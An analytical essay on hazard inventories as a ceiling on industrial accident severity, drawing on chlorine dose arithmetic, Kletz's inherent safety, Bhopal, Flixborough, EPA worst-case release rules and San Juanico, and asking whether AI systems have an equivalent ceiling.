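# Hazard inventory as a limit on accident severity, and whether AI systems have one

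## The claim that industrial accidents have a ceiling and software does not

A hazard inventory is the quantity of energy, toxic material or radioactivity that a system holds and an accident could release. Safety engineers use it to estimate in advance how bad an accident could get. The operator of a chlorine tank can weigh the contents, count the people who live within reach of the gas, and calculate the most deaths a leak could cause. A software agent is harder to assess this way because it has no obvious equivalent of the tank's contents to measure. It is an AI system that takes instructions in ordinary language, makes a plan and acts through other programs, often with nobody watching each step. Its operator can make a thousand copies of it in minutes, and can just as quickly give them all access to a payment system or the controls of a factory.

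The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, bases a site's legal duties on the quantity of hazardous substances it holds. For the most acutely toxic class, duties begin at 5 tonnes and become stricter at 20 tonnes. If the operator modifies a site so that its stock crosses from the lower tier to the upper, the law treats it as a new establishment. A software agent's access can expand greatly without anyone treating it as a new system.

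*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the view that the long record of industrial accidents cannot help anyone forecast how bad AI accidents will be. It says that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can often specify and bound the ways their systems fail, whereas frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) operates in open-ended settings that do not allow this. This point concerns listing failures, which is different from knowing a ceiling. A ceiling is a severity that no accident of a given system can exceed, however unlikely the accident, and an engineer may know it without having a complete list of the ways to reach it.

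### Why forecasters look to industry

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate for a new case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned its value in the 1970s, when his team in Israel was writing a textbook for a school course on decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, each member wrote down how long the rest would take, and the guesses centred on two years. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls then asking the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had all taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish.

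The method works only with a good reference class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) advises making the class broad enough to yield statistics and narrow enough that its members resemble the new case, which is harder when the new case involves new technology. In the paper's example, the promoters of Edinburgh's tram had budgeted £255 million plus 25% for contingencies. A review based on 46 comparable rail projects put the likelier cost at £357 million, with a 50% chance of going over, and advised £400 million for anyone who wanted to cut that chance to 20%. The 46 projects were enough to estimate these odds but not the largest possible overrun, and the paper concedes that the method may miss outcomes outside all precedent.

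The natural reference class for AI accidents would be earlier AI accidents, but these are few, and severe ones are the rarest. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data on 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The largest group, 567, involves malicious actors. Only 314 come under failures and limitations of the systems themselves, the category closest to industrial accidents. The typical entry is also mild. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), for example, 96 percent of the autonomous-vehicle incidents are classed as "negligible" or "minor". Three count as "substantial", but one of those involved the navigation app Waze during a 2017 wildfire, not a self-driving car. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also worried that developers publicise their successes and leave out failures, and that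 incident reports seldom make clear how much of the harm the AI caused.

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) points out that reliability engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models of the process they are judging, while AI laboratories have benchmarks. People therefore borrow from other fields. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for lessons in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, and Freitas Groff's *AI Reference Classes* (2023) lists candidate reference classes with reasons for and against each. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that systems with complex interactions and tightly linked parts, such as nuclear plants, are prone to unpredictable accidents, and adds the easy availability of AI as another factor. Perrow's theory is mainly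 about how readily accidents happen, so even if all of it holds for AI, it can't be used to estimate how many people the worst accident would kill.

### Severity and frequency, hazard and risk

Severity is how much harm one accident does, counted in deaths unless another unit is named. Frequency is how often accidents happen. For some purposes the two can be combined, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) does with a single scale on which "small and frequent" accidents form one category. But a ceiling applies only to severity. A workshop that injures somebody every week may have a much lower ceiling than a dam that stands for a century without incident.

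The European Union defines a hazard as an intrinsic property of a substance or situation with the potential to do damage, and a risk as the likelihood of a specific effect in a given period or in given circumstances. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with an ocean crossing. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*.

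Risk can be defined as a list of triplets, each with a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. The hazard is the same list without the likelihoods. On this definition, the ceiling on severity is the largest consequence on the list, so it depends only on the hazard. A safeguard that only makes bad scenarios rarer does not change the ceiling, but holding less of the dangerous material lowers it, which is the idea behind what engineers call inherent safety.

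Kaplan and Garrick also faced the objection that nobody can list every scenario, so the worst one may be missing. They proposed adding a residual category, "other", and estimating its probability from whatever evidence there is. That gives the unknown scenarios a likelihood but not a consequence. An inventory limits the consequence, because no more chlorine can get out than was there, even by a route that nobody thought of. Such a limit would be especially useful for AI systems, whose ways of failing are so hard to list.

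### Heavy tails

Human height, like many quantities, clusters around a typical value. The tallest man on record was 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8, according to Newman in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. City sizes vary far more: the largest American city has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town. They have a heavy tail, meaning that values far above the average are rare, but much less so than for heights. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) calculates that if American heights were distributed like city sizes, with about the same average as now, some 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

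Two hypothetical industries each have 1,000 accidents that kill ten or more people. In the first, the chance that an accident exceeds a given death toll halves with every ten additional deaths. In the second, that chance falls tenfold each time the toll rises tenfold.

| Expected number of accidents that kill | at least 10 | at least 100 | at least 1,000 | at least 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First industry (thin tail) | 1,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
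| Second industry (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

The two industries could look alike for a while to someone who followed only the small accidents. An observer who had seen only a hundred accidents in the second industry would have had a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none that killed a thousand people. When the distribution has a heavy tail, the worst accident so far is a poor guide to the worst one to come. A ceiling known in advance would be valuable because it doesn't depend on a long record of accidents.

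### The argument in five steps

The case against using industrial records runs like this:

1. An industrial accident cannot do more harm than its inventory, delivered to the people in range, allows.
2. Industrial severity records therefore come from distributions with ceilings that engineers can compute beforehand.
3. AI systems hold no such inventory, since operators can copy them, they act through networks, and they draw on external stores, meaning energy, poison, money or other potential for harm that someone else holds.
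4. So nobody can compute a comparable ceiling for them.
5. So industrial records cannot predict or limit the severity of AI accidents.

Step 1 is close to a truism, although a good deal hangs on "the people in range". Step 2 is a bigger move than it looks, because it passes from one tank to a record that pools thousands of different sites. Air crashes show what such a pool can look like. The simulation in *Heavy-tailed distributions in fatal traffic accidents* (2009) draws the deaths in each crash at random, between one and the capacity of the aircraft, and the results follow much the same heavy-tailed pattern as the real data. Every simulated crash has a ceiling that anyone could read off the seating plan, yet the pooled record still has a heavy tail. (The seating plan leaves out people on the ground, so even this ceiling depends on an assumption about who is in range.)

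Nuclear losses are harder to reconcile with step 2. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) divides incidents from 1957 to 2011 into five groups of 25 and estimates a tail exponent of about 0.7 for the larger financial losses in each group. The tail exponent measures how fast the chance of exceeding a given severity falls as severity rises; the second imaginary industry has an exponent of 1. A power law with no ceiling has no finite average if its exponent is 1 or below. Safety analysis had predicted a much milder tail, which the paper calls "bounded", but it uses that word for any risk with a finite average and variance, even if the risk has no maximum. The losses are also measured in dollars, and a reactor's stock of radioactive material may limit how many people receive a dangerous dose without limiting the cost of evacuating a city.

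Step 3 is appealing because of cases like a hypothetical one that Arnold and Toner (2021) wrote for policymakers in *AI Accidents*. A maker of driverless taxis sends its whole fleet a software update that mistakes Bruce Springsteen's face, printed on bus advertisements, for a pedestrian. The taxis brake sharply whenever they come near a bus, causing thousands of collisions across the country. No single taxi carries much energy, but the harm is large because every taxi has the same fault on the same day. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about insurance. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a defect at one of them could affect many customers at once.

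Another of Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios points to the opposite conclusion. A windstorm disrupts the sensors that a chemical plant's control software relies on, the vents stay open, and a cloud of chlorine drifts towards the city centre. The amount of chlorine the plant holds or can make limits the harm, whether a program or a tired operator left the vents open. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues more generally that an analyst has to assess the surrounding system along with the AI, because a bug that is merely amusing when a program exploits it inside a simulator would be dangerous in a vehicle or an industrial control system. Step 3 is plainly true of a program considered alone, but step 4 needs it to be true of a program together with everything it can affect, which is harder to determine.

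### What "no ceiling" can mean

The number of deaths from any cause is never literally "unbounded." In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 conflicts, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The tail of the distribution was so heavy that the average appeared infinite. They ruled this out because a war cannot kill more people than are alive, which was 7.2 billion in 2015. The same limit applies to AI accidents, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to insure a system or allow its release.

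A ceiling on accident severity may exist without anyone knowing it beforehand, and a known ceiling may be too high to matter. Passenger deaths in an airliner crash have a ceiling that is known beforehand and low enough to matter. The ceiling on war deaths is also known, but it is far too high to plan around. A warehouse whose owner keeps no record of the stock has a ceiling too, perhaps a low one, but nobody could state it until after a fire. How low the ceiling must be depends on who is asking. California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A proven ceiling of 40 deaths would rule out crossing the death threshold but not the damage threshold, while a proven ceiling of four million deaths would rule out neither.

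Step 4 is therefore defensible only as the claim that nobody can compute, before an accident, a ceiling for an AI system that is far enough below the trivial one to change a decision. The worst AI accidents so far are only weakly relevant to this claim. Trout and colleagues write that the upper bounds of incident severity appear to be rising, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over wrongful deaths in 2025 and 2026. These examples show a rise in the largest harm on record, which would happen with or without a ceiling because more people use the systems for more things.

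Step 5 does not fully follow from step 4, because it covers prediction as well as limits. If AI systems have no ceiling, industrial records cannot limit how severe their accidents could be, but the records may still help predict severity. Cirillo and Taleb point out that when a ceiling is very remote, the data look almost exactly as they would without one. The deadliest conflict in their data killed 19 percent of the world's population, and most came nowhere near that. If most industrial accidents also stop far short of what their inventories would allow, then the ceilings had little effect on the record, and the lack of a ceiling for AI is a weak reason to discard it. The ceiling matters far more for the average. With a tail as heavy as that of wars, the average is finite only because there is a ceiling, and Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of that average is at least one and a half times the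 average of the wars on record.

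## What a hazard inventory is and what it limits

Most industrial accidents do stop far short of what their inventories would allow, because a lot has to happen between the tank and the victims. For a poison, one line of arithmetic covers the steps:

deaths = M × f × s ÷ D, and never more than P

M is the hazard inventory. The release fraction, f, is the share of M that escapes, and s is the share of the escaped material that ends up in people's bodies. D is the dose that kills one person, and P, the exposed population, is everyone the accident can reach. Since f and s can't be more than 1, the store can kill at most M ÷ D people, regardless of the wind or how badly people respond. The ceiling on deaths is the lower of M ÷ D and P.

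| Factor | What decides it | Physical limit or circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory (M) | What the site holds or could produce | Physical limit |
| Release fraction (f) | Pressure, temperature, the size and position of the hole | Some of each, never above 1 |
| Share reaching people (s) | Wind, buildings, how fast people get away | Circumstance, never above 1 |
| Lethal dose (D) | The substance and the human body | Physical, and roughly constant |
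| Exposed population (P) | Where the site is and the time of day | Circumstance |

The inventory can be larger than a site's stock list suggests. At Seveso in Italy in 1976, a reaction ran out of control at a plant making trichlorophenol, and the reactor vented a cloud containing dioxin. Wilson points out in *Flixborough Versus Seveso* that dioxin was normally a very minor by-product, and that an unwanted side reaction had produced it in quantity. So M has to include whatever the contents could turn into. It must also include every tank that a single accident could open, since a fire under an intact tank of liquefied gas can raise the pressure until it bursts. External stores, which belong to someone else, count in the same way.

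Fuels and explosives need a different last step, because people die from heat or blast rather than from a dose. Poblete (2017), in *Methods of estimating fatalities from a major hazard accident*, calculates the distance at which half the people would be hurt, then counts everyone within that distance as a casualty and everyone beyond it as safe. The method assumes that the effect weakens with the square of the distance, so a source twice as strong covers twice the area and, if population density is even, hurts twice as many people.

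### How many people a tonne of chlorine can kill

Chlorine is the best-studied case. In 1982 Marshall, in *Quantification as a Means of Control of Toxic Hazards*, took about 150 milligrams as the dose with an even chance of killing an adult. One tonne contains nearly 6.7 million such doses. If each went into a different person, about half of those people would die, and Marshall puts the total at 3.5 million. (This is not quite a strict maximum, since some people would die from less, but the error is tiny beside the gaps that follow.)

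At Ypres in April 1915 the German army released 166 tonnes of chlorine against troops who had no protection and no warning. By Marshall's figures it killed about 5,000 men, or 30 per tonne, and he thought everything had favoured high casualties. Even so, the attackers released roughly 100,000 fatal doses for every man who died. He added that much the same was true of bullets in that war.

Industrial spills have killed far fewer people. Engineers summarise the record with a mortality index, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines as the average ratio of casualties to the mass released. A British advisory committee put the index for chlorine at about 3 deaths per 10 tonnes, a hundredth of the rate at Ypres. Nearly all the dead were employees.

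These figures give very different answers for a stock of 50 tonnes, which was the threshold for chlorine in the European directive then in draft:

| Assumption | Deaths from 50 tonnes of chlorine |
|---|---|
| Each lethal dose reaches a different person | 175 million |
| Everyone living within a kilometre dies | 4,000 |
| Same rate as at Ypres | 1,500 |
| Same rate as in past industrial spills | 15 |

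The second row uses a rough layout from Marshall. A circle with a one-kilometre radius covers about three square kilometres. He allots two of these to the factory and places 4,000 residents in the third, not counting the workforce. He expected a chlorine cloud to become harmless perhaps a kilometre downwind.

The number of lethal doses (M ÷ D) is more than 40,000 times the number of people in range. For a chlorine tank, the ceiling is therefore set by the number of people in range. Tank size matters mainly because it affects how far a deadly concentration can travel. Doubling the stock doubles M ÷ D, but it raises the ceiling only if the larger cloud would reach more people.

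The headcount can also change from one day to the next. The explosion at the Nypro chemical plant at Flixborough, in England, killed 28 workers late on a Saturday afternoon in June 1974. The main office block was empty, and HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* says a weekday explosion would have caused more casualties. For a gas cloud, an analyst also needs the wind speed and direction, the stability of the air, and a rough estimate of how many people would get indoors and seal the windows. Marshall warned that the final estimate can't be more accurate than the least accurate of these terms. Regulators who need a single worst-case figure therefore fix many of the terms by rule.

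Counting lethal doses is also a poor way to compare two poisons. By Marshall's figures, ammonia is only about 1/200 as toxic as chlorine, yet it has killed about 1/15 as many people per tonne spilled. Najjar (2007), in *Using historic accident data to estimate the potential fatalities*, rejected dose counting altogether after trying it on a release of 300 tonnes of ammonia in Mexico. The count came to 12.2 million lethal doses, but the release killed 12 people. The count was a correct upper limit on deaths, but it was about a million times too high to be useful to a designer.

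### Why a poison needs energy

Marshall argued that a poison needs "dispersive energy" to carry it to its victims. He called claims that an orange-sized lump of some poison could kill everyone in London largely meaningless, because they leave out how the poison would get into millions of bodies.

Chlorine boils at −34°C, so in a tank at ordinary temperatures only pressure keeps it liquid. If the tank fails, 25 to 30 percent of the spilled liquid turns to gas at once, and some authorities double that figure to allow for spray. The rest evaporates more slowly as it absorbs heat from the ground and the air. A gas kept liquid by refrigeration has to absorb all its heat from these sources, so it evaporates more gradually. Other liquids run downhill or spurt from a pump. A solid mostly stays where it is, unless an explosion or a jet of gas throws it out as dust.

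Marshall accordingly ranked gases liquefied under pressure as the most dangerous among stores of equal toxicity, followed by compressed gases, refrigerated liquids, liquids under pressure, liquids at ordinary temperature and pressure, and finally solids. The ranking concerns f and s in the formula, so two sites with the same M and D can still differ greatly in how much of the poison could reach anyone.

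The draft directive took little account of this. Its threshold for arsenic oxides was 100 to 500 kilograms, which treated them as 100 to 500 times as dangerous as chlorine, although they are solids and less toxic. Marshall's counterexample was an accident at Manfredonia in Italy, also in 1976, in which a high-pressure column burst and scattered about ten tonnes of arsenic oxides over ten square kilometres. Nobody died, and doctors who examined 200 people found 30 cases of slight poisoning. The threshold for mustard gas was one kilogram, which treated it as 50,000 times as dangerous as chlorine, though chlorine had killed more people per tonne in the First World War. Marshall proposed special controls only for pressurised systems containing more than about 1.4 million adult doses, with lower limits for poisons that persist in the environment.

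The exception for persistent poisons is large. The Seveso cloud contained only two or three kilograms of dioxin and killed nobody, but 733 people had to leave their homes for a long period and the accident cost about £70 million. Ranking substances by dispersive energy works well for deaths within the first hour or so, which is all Marshall meant it to cover, but much less well for contaminated land. Wilson had tried to put both kinds of harm on one scale by comparing the quantity of each substance that would endanger a square kilometre, or make it uninhabitable for a year. He chose area over deaths because estimating deaths would have meant guessing at evacuation, panic and population density, which can range from zero to thousands of people per hectare.

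### Kletz and the case for holding less

The plant at Flixborough oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, as a step towards making nylon. According to the University of Michigan (2021), it had six reactors in a row, each holding about 20 tons at 155°C and nearly eight times atmospheric pressure. After one reactor cracked, the company removed it and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, which failed about two months later. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS, 2004) estimates that 30 tons escaped before the cloud ignited. The five remaining reactors would have held about 100 tons, so their release fraction was roughly 0.3.

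The plant held so much cyclohexane because its process was inefficient. Only a little of the liquid reacted on each pass, and the rest went round again, getting what Kletz calls "free rides" (*Inherently Safer Plants*). Kletz was a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI and contributed to a government inquiry into the disaster's wider implications. He argued that the best way to make the plant safer was to convert more of the liquid on each pass and so hold less of it (Flavell-While, *Trevor Kletz*).

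Trevor Kletz made the general case for reducing inventories in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", and published it as an article the next year. In a passage that Dennis Hendershot quotes in CEP (2012), a chemical engineering magazine, Kletz wrote that designers had usually given no conscious thought to the size of the inventory, and that they would often succeed if they tried to reduce it. He did not call for a ban on large inventories. His argument became the core of inherent safety, which engineers now usually divide into four strategies: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

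The four strategies affect different parts of the formula. Minimising reduces M. Manufacturers once made nitroglycerine in one-ton batches that took two or three hours, until studies showed that the reaction needed only two minutes. They could then use a small continuous reactor, which did very little damage if it exploded. Substitution replaces the poison with a substance that has a higher lethal dose or is not poisonous. Moderation, such as storing ammonia cold instead of under pressure, reduces f and s but leaves M ÷ D unchanged. Simplification mostly makes accidents rarer. In Kletz's example, two valves on different floors took two people to operate, and moving one valve next to the other removed the chance that the two people would misunderstand each other.

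Engineers distinguish inherent safety from passive, active and procedural safety. Najjar illustrates all four with a chemical reactor:

| Kind of safety | How the design deals with excess pressure | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | The chemicals cannot generate any pressure | It cannot, for this hazard |
| Passive | The reaction can reach 150 psi, but the vessel can withstand 250 | Corrosion, a defect or physical damage |
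| Active | The vessel withstands only 15 psi; a device stops the feed at 5, and a disc bursts at 15 to relieve the pressure | The device acts too late, or the disc is blocked |
| Procedural | As above, but an operator watches the gauge and stops the feed | The operator misses the reading |

Hendershot notes in CEP that people disagree about whether a very strong vessel counts as inherent or passive, and he thinks the label doesn't matter if the design is good. The label does matter for a ceiling on severity, because a strong vessel limits the release only while it stays sound. The device and the operator are engineered caps, which are limits on loss that depend on a rule or mechanism working. The first design removes the worst case, while the other three only make it less likely, sometimes much less likely.

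The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, involved a chemical stock that the plant did not need. The Union Carbide pesticide plant made methyl isocyanate only as an intermediate, a substance to be turned into something else. The company kept a large stock of it in tanks for convenience, even though the plant was shut down at the time. Water got into the stock and a toxic cloud escaped. NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, gives a toll of at least 3,000 dead and more than 100,000 permanently injured; Flavell-While gives 2,000 deaths and Najjar 8,000. Afterwards, Union Carbide and other companies greatly reduced their stocks of such intermediates. They could do so quickly because, as Kletz puts it, the stocks had been convenient but not essential.

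Bhopal also shows that a mortality index can greatly underestimate the deaths from a single accident. Two years earlier, Marshall had judged that the thresholds for chlorine, ammonia and other common toxic gases corresponded to perhaps 10 to 50 deaths, with one to five among the public. He had good reason to think so. In Najjar's list, which runs to the end of the century, 52 chlorine accidents killed 195 people and 27 ammonia accidents killed 109. Bhopal, the only methyl isocyanate accident, killed about 26 times as many people as those 79 accidents combined. An average over past spills reflects the usual circumstances, and at Bhopal a large number of people lived close to the plant.

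### Do larger releases kill more people?

If the inventory limits severity, we might expect heavier releases to tend to kill more people. Najjar tested this on 631 accidents between 1911 and 2000, of which 512 were fires or explosions and 119 were toxic releases. She left out high explosives such as TNT. Her sources gave the mass for only 101 of the fires and explosions, and for some of these she had to use the vessel's full capacity.

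She measured the link with a rank correlation. It equals 1 if, in every pair of accidents, the one involving more mass killed more people, and it is close to 0 if mass and deaths are unrelated.

| Fires and explosions | Number | Rank correlation of mass and deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All with known mass | 101 | 0.30 |
| In processing | 43 | 0.31 |
| In storage | 18 | 0.34 |
| In transport | 34 | 0.04 |

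The overall link is weak but probably real. With so few cases, the figure for storage could easily be due to chance. It rises to 0.71 if the accidents that killed nobody are excluded, but that leaves only ten. Individual accidents vary widely around the trend. One tonne killed six people in one case, and 60 tonnes killed nobody in another. An explosion of 53.5 tonnes of propylene killed one person, while 23.5 tonnes from a road tanker killed 216 at a campsite at San Carlos in Spain. Wilson had similarly found that neither the quantity of toxic gas released nor the rate of release could account for the casualties.

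The picture looks much tidier after averaging. Najjar sorted the 101 accidents into classes by mass, worked out the deaths per tonne in each class, and fitted a curve:

deaths per tonne = 2.22 × m^−0.68

Here m is the mass in tonnes. The curve explains about 90 percent of the variation between classes. Multiplying both sides by m gives deaths = 2.22 × m^0.32, so a release ten times as heavy kills only about twice as many people.

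The 90 percent is less impressive than it sounds because, as Najjar points out, averaging within classes removes most of the scatter. Mass also appears on both sides of a plot of deaths per tonne against tonnes, so deaths per tonne would fall steadily as mass rose even if deaths had nothing to do with mass. The exponent would then be −1, whereas it would be 0 if deaths were proportional to mass. The fitted value of −0.68 is closer to no relationship than to a proportional one. However, small accidents that kill nobody often go unrecorded, which makes small releases look deadlier per tonne than they are, so the true link is probably somewhat stronger than the curve implies.

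When Najjar compared predictions with outcomes, the errors reached 70 deaths for the formula covering all fatal accidents, about 20 for processing accidents and 7 for storage. But she had excluded four accidents that killed more than 100 people each, on the grounds that nobody would now tolerate the conditions in which they happened. Those four caused 1,239 of the 1,876 deaths in her sample, or about two-thirds. One was the 1984 fire at a liquefied petroleum gas terminal in Mexico City, which involved 6,000 tonnes and killed 650 people. The curve above gives 36 deaths for that fire and 6 for San Carlos.

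Leaving these cases out may be reasonable for her purpose of helping designers choose between processes before they know where the plant will be built. But an estimate of how bad an accident can get should include them. The four accidents happened where many people were close by, and the formula has no term for the number of people nearby.

These data are consistent with the ceiling. If M ÷ D is far above the number of people in range at most sites, mass should predict deaths poorly, and it does. But the data are evidence against using the size of a store to estimate how many people an accident there will kill.

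A small enough store of hazardous material can rule out some kinds of accident. From past cases, Wilson concluded that an open-air explosion of ordinary hydrocarbon vapour needs a cloud of at least about 5 tonnes, a leak of about a tonne a minute, and a delay before ignition. A plant with two tonnes of cyclohexane could have a deadly fire, but on this evidence it could not have an explosion like the one at Flixborough.

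### When a smaller store means more deliveries

A plant that keeps less of a chemical may need deliveries more often. Wilson noticed that the regulations then proposed in Britain would cover a 10-tonne chlorine tank but not the 15-tonne road tanker that filled it. He thought the tanker must be more likely to have an accident. People who live near a plant can also prepare for an accident there, whereas a tanker can crash almost anywhere.

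Suppose a factory uses 600 tonnes of chlorine a year. Switching from 60-tonne rail cars to 15-tonne road tankers would cut the largest single load by three-quarters but raise the number of deliveries from ten to forty. The switch may not lower the ceiling at all, because 15 tonnes of chlorine could still kill more than 50 million people by the dose count. The limit is again the number of people near the tanker. A tanker on a city street may have a higher ceiling than a 60-tonne tank in open country.

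Najjar's totals give the objection some support. Sixty road and rail accidents involving fires or explosions killed 986 people, an average of 16 each. Storage accidents killed 25 on average, but without Mexico City the average is also 16. So, leaving out Mexico City, delivery accidents have been about as deadly on average as storage accidents, despite the smaller loads. The totals don't include tonnes delivered or stored, so they can't show which arrangement kills more people per year.

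The objection is strongest when a plant buys in the dangerous substance and orders smaller amounts. It hardly applies to an intermediate like the one at Bhopal, which a plant can make on site and use up straight away. A high output doesn't require a large stock. Kletz cites a calculation that a pipe five centimetres across can in theory carry 20,000 tonnes a year. *Flixborough 50 Years On*, in The Chemical Engineer, reports that some manufacturers already make phosgene, a very poisonous gas, on site and use it at once, so they neither store it nor send it by road. They still need chlorine to make it, and the store of chlorine then helps set the ceiling on how severe an accident at the site can be. In CEP, Hendershot advises calling a process inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, because a change that reduces one hazard will affect others and may introduce new ones.

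## Working out a worst case from the largest vessel

In the United States, thousands of industrial sites have to work out a worst case for the chemicals they hold. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced the requirement in 1996 as part of its Risk Management Program, which applies to any site with more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance in one process. For chlorine the threshold is 2,500 pounds, or 1.1 tonnes. The calculation, in section 68.25 of the program's regulations (40 CFR Part 68), has four steps:

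1. Find the greatest quantity held in any single vessel or pipe.
2. Assume that all of it escapes. A toxic gas escapes at a steady rate over ten minutes. A toxic liquid spills at once and then evaporates from a pool, which makes some allowance for what Marshall called dispersive energy. A flammable substance turns to vapour and explodes.
3. Work out how far the harm reaches. For a poison, this is the distance at which the concentration falls to a prescribed level, in a wind of 1.5 metres per second and the stable air of a calm, clear night. For an explosion, it is the distance at which the blast pressure falls to 1 pound per square inch (psi).
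4. Draw a circle of that radius around the vessel and count the people who live inside it.

According to *Accidental Releases Analyzing Worst Case Scenarios*, an outline from South Carolina's environmental regulator, SCDHEC, an operator working out the worst case may count only passive barriers and administrative limits on how much a vessel holds. This excludes sprays, automatic valves and other devices that have to act during the accident.

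Suppose a waterworks keeps ten cylinders, each containing 2,000 pounds of chlorine. EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) has a table of distances for chlorine, with separate columns for towns and open country. The population densities in this example are invented.

| Step | In a town | In open country |
|---|---|---|
| Largest vessel | 2,000 lb | 2,000 lb |
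| Release rate over ten minutes | 200 lb a minute | 200 lb a minute |
| Distance to the prescribed concentration | 1.3 miles | 3.0 miles |
| Area of the circle | 5.3 square miles | 28 square miles |
| People per square mile | 5,000 | 100 |
| Residents inside the circle | 27,000 | 2,800 |

The gas travels less far in a town because buildings stir the air and dilute it.

### 27,000 residents, but not 27,000 deaths

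The prescribed concentration for chlorine is about 3 parts per million. EPA took this figure from emergency guidelines, which define it as a level nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without suffering serious or lasting harm or becoming unable to escape. The agency considered using a lethal concentration but rejected it as not protective enough. The cloud would also drift in one direction and cover only a slice of the circle. At the average death rate of past industrial spills, the release of a one-ton cylinder would kill fewer than one person.

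The count also leaves out anyone who isn't a resident, so it would have missed all 28 workers who died at Flixborough, as well as anyone driving past. EPA's software reports every distance over 25 miles as 25 miles, as EPA's *Minimum and Maximum Distance to Endpoint* explains, although the regulation sets no such maximum.

### The other nine cylinders

The waterworks operator adds all ten cylinders together to find out whether the rule applies, but works out the worst case from only one. A single cylinder is below the 2,500-pound threshold, so the rule covers the site only because cylinders that are connected, or close enough to be involved in the same release, count as one process.

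EPA's *Do the quantities of interconnected vessels need to be aggregated* says that an operator does not have to add together the contents of two vessels joined through a closed valve, or include what might drain into a broken vessel from the equipment around it. The operator also does not have to model several vessels failing together, according to EPA's *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels*. A smaller vessel can replace the largest one in the worst case if its contents would reach further because it is hotter, under more pressure or closer to the fence.

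An administrative limit can reduce the quantity further. If the operator's procedures limit a tank to half full, the worst case is half a tank, plus anything workers might add in an emergency. EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* reasons that such limits had been reliable in the past and that giving credit for them would encourage firms to hold less. This reasoning has some merit, since an inspector can check a fill level on any day, whereas an automatic valve has to work at the moment of the accident. But a written limit is still a procedural form of engineered cap, and engineered caps can fail. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a gauge stuck and a safety switch failed, and a petrol tank overflowed until the vapour exploded.

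The size of the circle affects a firm's legal duties. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes a system in which a process qualifies for the lightest duties if its worst-case circle contains no public places, such as schools or hospitals, and it has had no accident with off-site effects in the past five years. A firm could therefore reduce its duties by dividing one large tank into many small ones. Smaller tanks make the failure of any one tank less serious, but they do much less to limit the harm from a fire that spreads through all of them.

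In June 2005 a propylene cylinder caught fire at a Praxair gas depot in St Louis, and the fire spread, burning 8,000 cylinders, almost the depot's whole stock of flammable gas. Exploding cylinders flew up to 800 feet. The official worst case counts only the largest vessel, so if the cylinders were all the same size, it would have been one eight-thousandth of what burned. EPA cited the fire in 2014 when it asked the public whether operators should add up small containers stored together, and whether they should consider accidents that spread between neighbouring sites linked by pipelines. It thought the existing rule gave a reasonable estimate in most cases. In its answers to operators, some of them updated in April 2026, EPA still specifies a single vessel.

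### San Juanico

The most severe test of the single-vessel rule is the disaster at San Juan Ixhuatepec, or San Juanico, on the edge of Mexico City. A depot there stored liquefied petroleum gas in six large spheres and 48 smaller cylinders. Early on 19 November 1984, while a pipeline was filling the depot, a pipe between a sphere and some of the cylinders broke. Gas leaked for five to ten minutes, drifted to a flare and caught fire. The flames heated nearby tanks until they burst, which spread the fire to others. The explosions lasted about an hour and a half. This was the 6,000-tonne fire that Najjar left out of her formula, and other accounts put the death toll nearer 500 than her 650.

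Each of the two biggest spheres held about 1,100 tonnes. An operator following the American rule would therefore have counted less than a fifth of the gas on the site.

For explosions, EPA's guidance compares the fuel with TNT. This kind of gas holds about ten times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, and the rule assumes that a tenth of the energy goes into the blast. The two factors roughly cancel, which leaves a simple formula:

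distance to 1 psi, in metres = 17 × cube root of the mass in kilograms

The radius is about 1.75 kilometres for one sphere and 3.1 kilometres for the whole depot. Most of the people who died lived within about 300 metres of the tanks. The rule would therefore have given a circle much wider than the area where most people died, even though it left out most of the gas.

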